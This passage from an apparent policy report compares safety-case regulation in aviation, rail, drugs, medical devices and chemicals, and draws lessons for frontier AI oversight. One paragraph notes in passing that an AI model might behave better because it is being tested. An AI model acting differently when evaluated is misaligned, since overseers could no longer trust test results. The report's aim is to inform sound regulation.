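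Shorter safety cases are the easier part of the programme to defend. HSE moved in the same direction offshore in 2005, when it wanted its staff to spend less time on documents and more on inspections. The recommendations on how far companies must reduce risk are more contentious. One would treat a risk at or below the "broadly acceptable" level as low enough, unless there were strong and compelling reasons to reduce it further. Another would let a company refuse a precaution if its cost was out of proportion to its benefit, even if it was not *grossly* so.

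Both changes would probably stop some companies from buying expensive equipment that does almost nothing. They would also make it easier to win the argument that the railways won against automatic train protection. The taskforce's proposed proportionality test includes whether a precaution "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". Under a similar test for AI, a developer could argue against a safeguard by saying that it would make a useful model too expensive to release.

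## Accident inquiries and audits of safety cases

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) gives the clearest account of how a particular safety case came to be wrong, which histories of oil, rail and nuclear power seldom show because they deal mainly with what regulators demanded and what companies bought. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report placed much of the blame on a safety case, completed only the year before the fire, that had missed the danger.

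### Three organisations and one assumption

Military regulations had required safety cases for aircraft since September 2002. According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had modified the plane, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. BAE did most of the analysis, in a programme that the Polish aviation publisher Altair values at £400,000.

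The people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew, and Haddon-Cave blames this assumption for turning the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

Even before the fire, 30 years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it sounded. The RAF had already lost at least three Nimrods, and the crew of one had ditched it after a fire they could not put out. The manufacturer had also changed the design, adding a second hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave found that both played a crucial part in the loss of XV230. By 2005 the fleet had flown with the full combination for only about 16 years. If that combination had a 1 in 30 chance of destroying an aircraft each year, the fleet would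 still have had a 58% chance of getting through those 16 years without losing an aircraft that way.

AI developers can make the same mistake by inferring that a new model is safe because earlier ones caused no catastrophe. Their track records are much shorter, and each model differs from the last.

### One fire hazard, from analysis to approval

The fire started at a pipe system that included the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another. The duct let the crew shut engines down in flight and restart them, according to a Society of Petroleum Engineers summary of the case. It ran through the bottom of a bay next to a fuel tank, close to fuel pipes, and could reach about 400 degrees. Any fuel that got into the bay could collect there and ignite.

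BAE's engineers had listed this danger as Hazard H73, but much of the safety case's information about fire in that bay was false. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator the ministry created after the Review, explains this in detail.

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in this part of the plane | There was no such system there |
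| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in some places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

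At the estimated rate of one leak per million flying hours, the RAF would have needed more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night to produce 30 leaks a year. The discrepancy is smaller if the estimate applied to each coupling, since an aircraft has many, but the Military Aviation Authority still considers the estimate far too optimistic.

The safety case also missed the most likely source of the fuel, a valve just in front of the bay that could release fuel during mid-air refuelling. Earlier flights had shown that this fuel could run back along the outside of the plane and seep in again through joints.

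Finding these errors did not take advanced analysis, since crews used the duct in flight and mechanics repaired the leaking couplings. But Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reports that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. One false claim can also make another harder to notice, because someone who believes that a bay has a system for putting out fires has less reason to ask how a fire might start there.

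BAE never properly assessed hazard H73, which was among both the 40% of all hazards it left "open" and the 30% it left "unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. It was trying to persuade others to sign off the work, at a time when nobody was disputing whether the Nimrod should keep flying.

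The ministry's team could have discovered the problem by reading BAE's reports carefully. Instead it put a relatively junior person in charge, failed to check the work and, according to Haddon-Cave, signed it off during a PowerPoint session. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports.

The ministry's team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thinks should have been taken as a warning. Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". He thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have led to further action.

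In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer, but his own Review shows that the ministry decided the final grade of the fatal hazard. Outsourcing explains many of the factual errors, but officials responsible for the aircraft had the last chance to correct them.

### A reviewer with no reason to refuse

Those officials had other priorities. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes how their part of the ministry had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while reorganising repeatedly. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. In 1998 an inspection team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people, but officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The Nimrod's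 replacement was also late, and the RAF needed the old planes for Iraq and Afghanistan.

The ministry was the customer, the operator and the judge, which is a worse conflict of interest than Railtrack's. Rejecting the safety case would have meant losing money it was supposed to save and aircraft it was using. Money went into documents, while the bay still had no way to put out a fire. The Nimrod is therefore a poor test of burden reversal under a reviewer willing to refuse, and much better evidence of what happens when a law requires a safety case but nobody expects a refusal.

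The companies and some outsiders did not accept all of this. BAE said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and Haddon-Cave considers three possible sources of the fuel, but he had no doubt that the hot duct ignited it. A campaign website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the failings began in the late 1980s and that he blamed the wrong people. If the failings did begin that early, the cuts after 1998 explain less, but the safety case still contained errors.

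### What an inquiry into one crash cannot measure

Some critics treat the safety case as a cause of the Nimrod crash rather than a missed chance to prevent it. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe.

That is probably too strong. The dangerous design was introduced between 1969 and 1989, long before anyone wrote a safety case for the plane, which might well have burned without one. The safety case could have made things worse by reassuring people, as Haddon-Cave believes it did, or by replacing better checks. The ministry did lose its flight safety inspectorate and its full airworthiness audits in those years, but the Review attributes this to cuts and reorganisation.

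The Review also cannot show how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave investigated this one because a plane caught fire, and nobody holds a public inquiry when an engineer writing a safety case notices a dangerous pipe and has it moved. His account of the crash would be the same whether one in ten safety cases were as bad as the Nimrod's or two in three. He also knew which of the many hazards to look up, while the people writing the safety case did not.

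Haddon-Cave also looked beyond the Nimrod and listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him as finding problems with "a significant proportion" of these safety cases. This suggests that the Nimrod was not an isolated case, but the phrase is too vague to use as a rate. Several of the faults concern money. Consultants who had sometimes never seen the aircraft produced huge documents, partly to justify their invoices. In some firms, secretaries had prepared the documents.

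### Leveson's argument about bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases have a deeper problem that would affect even honest and competent authors. Because of confirmation bias, people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and discount the rest. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe starts with that conclusion. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo the main problems Haddon-Cave found.

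How a task is worded could plausibly matter a good deal. An engineer asked to show that fuel cannot reach a hot pipe will look for insulation and reliable couplings, and is less likely to think of the valve in front of the bay than if asked to list every way that fuel could reach the pipe.

In *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarises another of Leveson's concerns, that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of opposing them. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, argues that producing a safety case free of this confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

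Financial pressure has a similar effect. Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, has described the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers start writing only after they have finished the design. While writing it, they discover that something does not work as intended. Redesigning the system would be expensive and embarrassing, so they argue that the fault is acceptable.

The difference between bias and concealment matters when designing a rule. Penalties for misleading a regulator might have deterred BAE from hiding its open hazards, but they would not have changed the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because people sincerely believed it.

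### The reply from defenders of safety cases

Defenders of safety cases rarely deny that confirmation bias exists, but they dispute that it affects safety cases more than the alternatives. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked in the same discussion why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it too.

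A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), reads Leveson as claiming that people wrongly judge a system safe more often when they use safety cases than when they tick off specific precautions. The contributor accepts that this may be true of the American oil industry but doubts that confirmation bias is the reason. In another message, a participant who knows many professional assessors reports no systematic difference between those who work with safety cases and those who do not. Some companies submit the same arguments about the same equipment under both systems. This testimony is useful, but it comes from personal experience, and assessors who share a bias might not notice it in one another.

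Specific rules also lead people to satisfy the wording and miss the purpose. The same participant criticises IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, for letting companies reuse old software if they have adequate documentation of its record, which the participant considers a weak requirement. Companies can meet it as a formality, and it encourages much the same "safe anyway" reasoning as in the Nimrod safety case.

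A rule can make equipment worse. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes a rule that required fire-drenching equipment to cover a wide area. Sea water corroded the nozzles, so they kept blocking. Inspectors had the blocked ones cleared, but others had blocked by the next inspection. Much of the area could not sustain a fire, so if the rule had let the company choose where to put the nozzles, it could have used fewer, much larger ones that would not have blocked.

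Kelly (2011) adds in *Safety Cases* that prescriptive rules often come without a stated reason. An engineer who does not know why a rule exists cannot tell whether it suits a new design.

These replies show that rules can fail, but not which approach fails more often. A rule requiring fire suppression wherever fuel pipes run beside hot ducts would have helped the crew of XV230, if someone had thought to write it. The lack of past AI accidents makes such rules hard to write, but it also gives reviewers fewer known failures to check a safety case against.

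### Audits and experiments

The obvious way to settle the dispute is to examine many ordinary safety cases, including those for systems that never had an accident, but researchers have done surprisingly little of this. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) read three real safety cases while developing a list of common types of faulty reasoning for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Such a small sample can show that a kind of error occurs in practice, but not how common it is. Even if three safety cases picked at random all had serious faults, the true share with serious faults could be as low as 37%.

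Some systems turn out to be safe even though the arguments for their safety are seriously flawed, a point made in the 2014 mailing-list discussion. To measure the harm from flawed arguments, an audit would have to compare the arguments with later accidents, which are rare.

Regulators have examined more safety cases but have not reported how often they found faults. After the Review, audits by the Military Aviation Authority found that people still poorly understood how to develop a sound safety case. The authority concluded that a safety case was too often just a store of evidence, not connected to the claim that the aircraft was safe. It commissioned a study of the problem, which reported in October 2016, a decade after the crash. The ministry had strong reasons to improve by then, so the fact that the problem persisted suggests that guidance alone is unlikely to fix it.

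Audits can fail in the same way as the documents they examine. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. Food inspectors have made similar mistakes. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, describes inspectors who missed every fault in a butcher's written hazard plan. The plan made false claims about quality awards, listed cooling speeds that were physically impossible, and left out bought-in meat. Errors in handling that meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning.

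A regulator could test fairly cheaply whether reviewers notice such errors by putting one disqualifying error in each of 20 mock safety cases, mixing them with sound ones, and counting how many of the flawed ones its reviewers rejected. If they rejected 12, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 0.6, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.81. That range covers both rates in the earlier worked example, so 20 cases would be too few to show whether a developer had reason to pay for safety. With 60 rejections out of 100, the range would narrow to about 0.5 to 0.7. Reviewers would probably try harder if they knew about the test, so the measured rate would be too high unless the regulator slipped the mock cases into their normal work.

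Some researchers have proposed calculating a numerical degree of confidence in a safety argument to help reviewers decide whether it is strong enough. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study published by NASA, found little evidence that any of these calculations would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually presented one example in which the answer looked plausible, rather than a controlled experiment or a comparison with past cases.

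Reviews of the wider literature are no more conclusive. Rinehart's 2017 report collected many claims about the benefits of safety cases, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins weigh such claims against the objections. They reject some objections as based on false premises, such as that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Like Buhl and colleagues, they find little empirical evidence of the benefits, though they note that the same is true of most safety activities. Leveson's comparison is therefore neither proven nor disproven, since experiments have not established the value of the rival methods either.

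### Remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. They would be short and readable, front-line crews and mechanics would have a major role in writing them, and the regulator would own them. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid similarly thought a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and identify where more work is needed.

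The government accepted much of the Review. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists the creation of a military aviation authority among its main measures. Yet that authority's manual still uses the term "safety case", which it defines as a compelling argument that an aircraft is safe, so the ministry never properly tested the new name the Review proposed. Haddon-Cave's recommendations have had more influence as a list of mistakes to avoid, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation includes them in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

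The evidence for writing safety cases in-house is somewhat better, although it comes from witnesses rather than measurements. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, a senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective", and several executives said that their employees' contributions had been surprisingly valuable. An AI developer would involve, among others, the engineers who run a model's monitoring systems and know how often those systems fail. But Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces and their regulator to take over the writing from industry. A frontier AI regulator that did the same would take the burden of proof back from the developer.

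Another remedy is to make the developer record the best arguments against its own conclusion and answer each of them. This addresses Leveson's concern, because somebody has to look for reasons the system might be unsafe. Developers may, however, choose weak objections that they can easily answer. Writing doubts down is also not enough. In the Nimrod case, BAE's reports recorded that a large share of the hazards were still open, but the people who approved the reports had not read that far. A record of objections would be more useful if an unanswered one automatically blocked approval, as HSE's most serious objections did offshore.

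A regulator could also pay reviewers for finding faults. QinetiQ was officially independent, but it had little to gain from reading carefully and could complete its task just by signing. Suppose a reviewer earns a fixed fee of £50,000, and reading the reports properly would cost £20,000 in staff time. Skipping the reading raises its profit from £30,000 to £50,000. If it also earned £100,000 for each serious fault it found, reading the reports would increase its profit whenever it expected to find more than one such fault in every five safety cases.

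Paying reviewers by results would give them a reason to exaggerate the faults they find. Somebody else would have to judge which faults were serious, and developers would dispute those judgements. Reviewers would also need skills that payment alone cannot provide. Kelly warns that safety-case systems often train people to build arguments but neglect the ability to critique them. None of these sources reports a trial of paying reviewers by results, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives.

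Publishing a safety case would let people with no stake in its approval look for errors. Almost nobody could do this for the Nimrod, because the full safety case could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. A single member of the aircrew could have corrected the claim that the duct was hot only during engine start. This is an argument for showing a safety case to the people who operate a system, even if the public never sees it.

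Wider publication might help more with AI, since many people outside the developers can test a released model and compare the results with the developer's claims. It would help less with claims about internal safeguards or unreleased models. It could also make developers less candid, because a company that expects its critics to read every page has a reason to classify an open hazard as "tolerable" before publishing.

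## Drugs and medical devices: statistical studies of approval rules

Medicine offers far more data than accident inquiries, which examine one failure at a time, or audits of ordinary safety cases, which are rare. In the United States, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell drugs and many medical devices. Congress and the FDA have changed how much proof they require, sometimes for only some products, so economists can compare how companies behaved under stricter and looser requirements.

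Economists can count new products, patents and reported injuries. None of these studies separates investment in safety from spending on persuasion, though HSE's offshore survey partly did.

### The 1962 drug amendments

American drug companies have had to show the FDA that new drugs are safe since 1938. Until 1962, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't reject it within a fixed period of up to 180 days, according to Peltzman (1973), *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Senator Kefauver had held hearings on companies that sold doubtful new drugs at high prices. His bill gained support after European mothers who had taken the drug thalidomide gave birth to deformed babies. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but some doctors had received it for experiments.

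The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. They also gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the time limit, so a slow or undecided FDA then kept a drug off the market. This completed the shift in the burden of proof that the 1938 law had begun. Studies of the amendments therefore measure what happened when the burden became heavier for companies that already had to prove safety.

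Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) per year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 per year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate each year's new drugs to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. That relationship predicts about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies actually introduced. Peltzman attributes the whole difference to the amendments.

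That is a strong conclusion to draw from 15 yearly observations. The method counts the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law, unless the equation includes it. The equation does explain an earlier drop, from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, which supports it. But that drop also shows how much the number of new drugs could change without a new law.

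### Whether the lost drugs were useful

A fall in the number of new drugs would be a good result if the drugs kept off the market didn't work. Peltzman looked for signs of this in how buyers behaved. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of drugs introduced in those years should have dropped as doctors learned from experience, but four years after introduction the drugs' market share had barely changed. Hospitals, which often had expert committees to choose drugs, bought less of them at first. After four years, the drugs' share of hospital sales in the relevant categories had doubled to about 12%, close to the 14% they held elsewhere.

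Expert opinion was slightly more favorable to the law. Peltzman used the American Medical Association's drug evaluations to flag every drug that might be ineffective, or no better than a cheaper one. He flagged 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. So the later drugs were probably better on average, but not by enough to explain the fall in new drugs. Applying those proportions to the yearly averages still gives a fall in unflagged drugs from about 33 a year to about 15.

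The FDA replied that the number of *important* new drugs had stayed stable. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out that experts don't agree on which drugs are important, and that most academic lists show a decline. New drugs' yearly sales also fell as a share of the market, from 20% for the new drugs of 1957–61 to 5.5% for those of 1967–71.

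Peltzman concluded that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases would. This figure leaves out most of what a safety regulator cares about. Peltzman dealt with drug safety in separate work and conceded that the method is inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. Because the estimate excludes disasters like thalidomide, it can't be used to judge whether a rule meant to prevent AI catastrophes would be worthwhile.

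### Whether the law caused the fall

Grabowski and colleagues list several other possible causes. Researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Better laboratory science may have led companies to run more safety tests for their own protection. And thalidomide may have frightened doctors and companies so badly that the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", as the economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee.

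To separate these causes from the law, they compared the United States with Britain. Britain also had good drug companies and had suffered from thalidomide directly, but it did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. They measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell by a factor of about 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States without the law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new American drug. Their more careful estimates are that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3.

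Two of the biases make this estimate too low. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies developed many drugs with American customers in mind, so regulation also caused part of the British decline. However, the British figures cover only two years before the change, and the method assumes that fear and fading opportunities affected both countries equally. Later data support the paper's conclusion. After Britain began requiring proof in 1971, its productivity fell by 58%, while American productivity fell by 26%.

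The evidence is good enough to conclude that the 1962 law caused a substantial part of the decline. Peltzman thought the law caused all of it, which is probably an overestimate.

### Trials that companies had little reason to run

Fewer drugs per research dollar is ambiguous evidence about investment. A company that has to run a large trial before selling a drug spends more on each drug, but the company and its regulator also learn whether the drug works. Because the studies measure productivity in drugs per research dollar, the money spent to learn this counts as lost productivity.

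Before 1962, drug companies had little reason to pay for good trials, which could only make failed drugs harder to sell. A former medical director at one company told Kefauver's hearings that the trouble with the industry was that "they market so many of their failures".

After the law passed, testing grew even as new drugs became scarcer. Industry research spending rose severalfold, according to Grabowski and colleagues, and Peltzman found that research spending per new drug in 1965–69 was about twice what the earlier trend predicted. About one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market in the 1950s, but fewer than one in ten did by the 1970s. Combining these rates with Peltzman's counts of new drugs gives a crude estimate that companies tested roughly 125 new compounds in people for each year's approvals before the law and at least 160 after it. This suggests that total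 testing rose, not just testing per approved drug.

Supporters of burden reversal should see a rise in abandoned drugs as a good sign, because it means companies were giving up products after testing them. Some of those drugs must have failed their trials, but others may have been good drugs whose makers could not afford to finish the proof, as Henry and Ottaviani's model would predict. We can't tell from the totals how many drugs were abandoned for each reason.

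Hospitals and doctors historically adopted medical devices with little scientific evidence, according to *Regulatory approval of new medical devices*. Companies now supply a great deal of clinical proof where the FDA demands it. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, examined 27 devices that had received priority review and found that the main trials lasted a median of three years. Makers of moderate-risk devices, who usually don't need clinical proof, seldom submit any. Riskier devices would deserve longer trials under any system, but it is hard to believe that companies would run three-year trials so consistently if they could sell without them.

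The law did not make companies share what they learned. The FDA took about ten years to announce lighter rules for daily-wear soft contact lenses, largely because the data that justified the change was in confidential applications.

### Devices moved to lighter approval

That contact lens decision is one of the cases in *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025), the most detailed study of approval rules for devices. The study is based on the FDA's three classes of device. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence, and approval costs a company about $75 million on average. For a Class II device, the company usually has to show that it resembles one already on sale, which costs about $24 million. Most Class I devices need little more than a registered factory. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which had some reason to exaggerate.

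The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. Rogers compares what happened to those types with what happened to similar types that stayed put, and treats the difference as the effect of the move. Everything then depends on the comparison group, so Rogers uses three:

- types with similar numbers of patents, applications or injuries beforehand
- types that treat similar conditions, such as extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved
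- types that the FDA moved to a lower class only after the study period

Rogers also leaves out moves from Class III that companies requested. A company is most likely to request lighter rules when it already has something to sell, so including those cases would exaggerate the effect.

The table shows the results using the first comparison group, which Rogers prefers. The figures are yearly averages for one type of device, and "uncertain" marks changes that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

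| | Class III to II: before | Change | Class II to I: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (uncertain) |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (uncertain) | 0.21 | −0.4 (uncertain) |

Moving devices from Class III to Class II more than doubled patents, and estimates using the other comparison groups are even larger. Device applications rose by about 850% among companies with little FDA experience, compared with 50% among the most experienced. The heavier rule had evidently protected companies that knew how to get approval.

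The injury figures are less reassuring than Rogers's summary, which reports that severe events do not increase. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalisations rose from 0.25 a year to more than 3. The other two comparisons show increases of about the same size, but these could be due to chance. Some of the rise must come from greater use, since the number of new devices submitted to the FDA roughly quadrupled. Rogers could not adjust for use because too few of these devices appear in the insurance data. This part of the study covers only 12 device types, so its results do not rule out that requiring clinical proof had prevented many injuries.

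For the move from Class II to Class I, the estimated fall in hospitalisations is larger than the original number, which is possible because the fall is measured relative to the comparison group. Manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, the year of the first of these moves. Reported injuries therefore rose generally, but they rose less for the devices under lighter rules. Rogers finds the same pattern in reports from people other than manufacturers, and in a smaller group of devices after adjusting for use. Product recalls also fell by about half relative to similar devices, though only from about seven years after the move.

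### Approval as a shield from lawsuits

Rogers attributes the improvement in device safety under lighter regulatory checks to companies losing a defence in court. In the 1990s, judges often dismissed injury claims against makers of Class II devices because the FDA had cleared the product. Makers of Class I devices had no such defence. On this account, companies whose devices moved to Class I became more careful because injured patients could now sue them.

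Some of the evidence fits well with the explanation that the threat of lawsuits made devices safer. Large companies, which have the most to lose in court, improved more than small ones, which can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 additional device types to Class I, most of which had already lost their legal protection. Patents from new firms nearly doubled within two years, but injuries did not fall.

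That last result counts against a rival explanation. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a blog post on an earlier version of the study, argues that innovation itself makes devices safer, because the old rules tied companies to outdated designs. If so, the burst of innovation after 2015 should also have reduced injuries. It may still do so, since recalls took about seven years to fall after the moves of the 1990s, and Rogers can follow the 2015 group for only about eight.

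The timing of the court decisions is a bigger problem for the liability explanation. In 1996 the Supreme Court weakened the legal protection of Class II devices in general, so devices that moved to Class I in 1996 or 1998 might have lost much of that protection even if the FDA had not reclassified them. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the move.

Rogers also finds that patents mentioning safety became more common after the move to Class I. This is the closest these studies come to measuring safety investment directly, but the measure records only whether a device type had at least one such patent in a year. A general rise in patenting would increase it even if inventors cared no more about safety than before.

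None of this shows that lawsuits can replace approval for a new technology. The FDA chose devices for lighter rules because they had good safety records and it understood them well. When Rogers compares device types by age, lighter rules tend to make younger types more dangerous and older ones safer. For moves from Class III, the estimated dividing line is about 30 years after a type first appears, and for moves from Class II it is 63 years. These estimates are rough, but frontier AI is younger than both. Rogers's results give some support to the earlier argument against shielding developers of approved AI systems from lawsuits.

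### The cost of going first

Approval rules can also put the first applicant at a disadvantage. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data and found that the first device of a new kind spends about 34% longer in the approval process than the next one. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the extra time equals 16–21% of the period a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. As a result, smaller companies are less likely to go first. In drugs, by contrast, the approval process can favour the pioneer.

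Comparing the first and second devices of the same kind controls for many differences between markets, but some differences between the products remain. A pioneer's device may take longer to approve because it has more unsolved problems, in which case some of the delay is useful scrutiny. Stern thinks part of the delay comes from uncertainty about what the regulator wants, which earlier guidance could reduce.

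The first safety case for a model with a new ability could take longer for the same reason. Rivals that copied the accepted argument would avoid that delay, which gives each developer another reason to let someone else go first.

Longer protection from competition could offset some of the time device makers lose to approval. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 model in which three extra years of patent-like protection for the riskiest devices raise development effort in Europe by about 13%. The stated margin of error is less than one percentage point either way, but it doesn't account for the possibility that real companies behave differently from the model. The same review notes that, until recently, the claim that delays under Europe's device rules reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports.

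### Differences that matter for frontier AI

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and they watch and copy one another. If a rule applied to all of them, researchers would have no comparison group, and even a rule that covered half of them would provide a smaller sample than Rogers's 12 device types. The cost of approval would also matter less, because a $75 million bill can bankrupt a device start-up but not a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The large increase in new firms after device rules were relaxed is therefore a poor guide to how a stricter rule would affect frontier AI.

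The FDA can also ask for a kind of evidence that an AI reviewer mostly can't. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, a trial with about 400 patients in each group will probably detect it. No such trial could confirm that the chance of a catastrophe is less than one in ten million per year. Even if every year of operation were an independent test, it would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe to support that claim with 95% confidence. A model might also behave better because it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Developers can run controlled trials on narrower questions, such as whether a model helps amateurs with dangerous laboratory work, and a proof requirement would probably produce more of those. But in medicine people already knew how to run the necessary trials, and the law only had to make companies pay for them, whereas the tests needed for much of AI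 safety have yet to be invented.

Finally, patients and doctors can often tell when a drug isn't working. The 16 pre-1962 drugs that Peltzman flagged lost about 13% of their market share each year, which gave companies some reason to avoid selling bad drugs even without the law. But a business whose AI model does its accounts well has little reason to stop paying for it just because the model could also help a stranger build a weapon, and the weapon's victims may never have been customers.

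## Avoiding coverage and moving work elsewhere

American drug companies could not avoid the 1962 amendments if they wanted to sell new drugs at home. A frontier AI developer might escape a proof-of-safety rule more easily, by keeping a system outside the rule's coverage or moving the work to another country.

In the earlier worked example, the developer earned 1,000 without a rule, but at most 840 with the better reviewer and 880 with the weaker one. Escaping the rule is therefore worth 160 to the developer with the better reviewer and 120 with the weaker one.

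Improving the reviewer can therefore make an unsafe release more likely if developers can still avoid review. Suppose a redesign costing 140 would take the system outside the rule without changing its risk. With the weaker reviewer, the developer accepts review, and the chance of an unsafe release is 40%. If the government doubles the reviewer's detection rate, the developer pays for the redesign instead and spends nothing on safety, and the chance rises to 50%.

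### Staying just below a threshold

The European chemicals law REACH requires companies to supply safety data on the substances they make or import, with more data required for larger yearly quantities. In January 2022 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) sent the German company BASF a draft order for further studies of an industrial chemical it had registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. Four months later BASF moved its registration to the band for 10 to 100 tonnes, which requires fewer studies.

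BASF explained that its one large customer had cut its orders. ECHA disregarded the change because BASF had still been producing at the higher level in 2021. In *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024), the ECHA Board of Appeal found that this was a mistake because ECHA had looked at one year's production and had not considered BASF's explanation. The board ruled that ECHA had to prove the company was abusing the procedure, and annulled the part of the order that depended on the higher band.

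Nobody established that BASF had done anything improper. But while REACH requires companies to provide evidence about their chemicals, the regulator had to show that a company was avoiding this requirement. An AI law could easily have the same gap, which it could close by making developers prove that their systems fall below the threshold.

ECHA had refused to consider any reduction in tonnage that a company made after receiving a draft order. An earlier appeal ruling ended that policy in 2021, according to the law firm Steptoe. ECHA (2022) then announced that companies making such a reduction would have to prove their volumes. The dispute over the policy suggests that BASF was not the only company to change bands at this stage, but it does not show how many did so to avoid tests.

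In BASF's case, another company had registered the same chemical in the higher band and still had to supply the studies, so the public lost less than it might seem. A frontier model usually has only one developer, so if that developer escapes the rule, nobody else has to do the tests.

British builders have also stayed below a threshold. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, the government banned combustible cladding on new residential buildings of 18 metres or more. The official in charge of building safety reform later told a conference that "some builders are avoiding the rules by building below 18m", according to the trade magazine Building. An architect on an expert fire safety panel told Inside Housing that people were "gaming the system" by stopping at six storeys.

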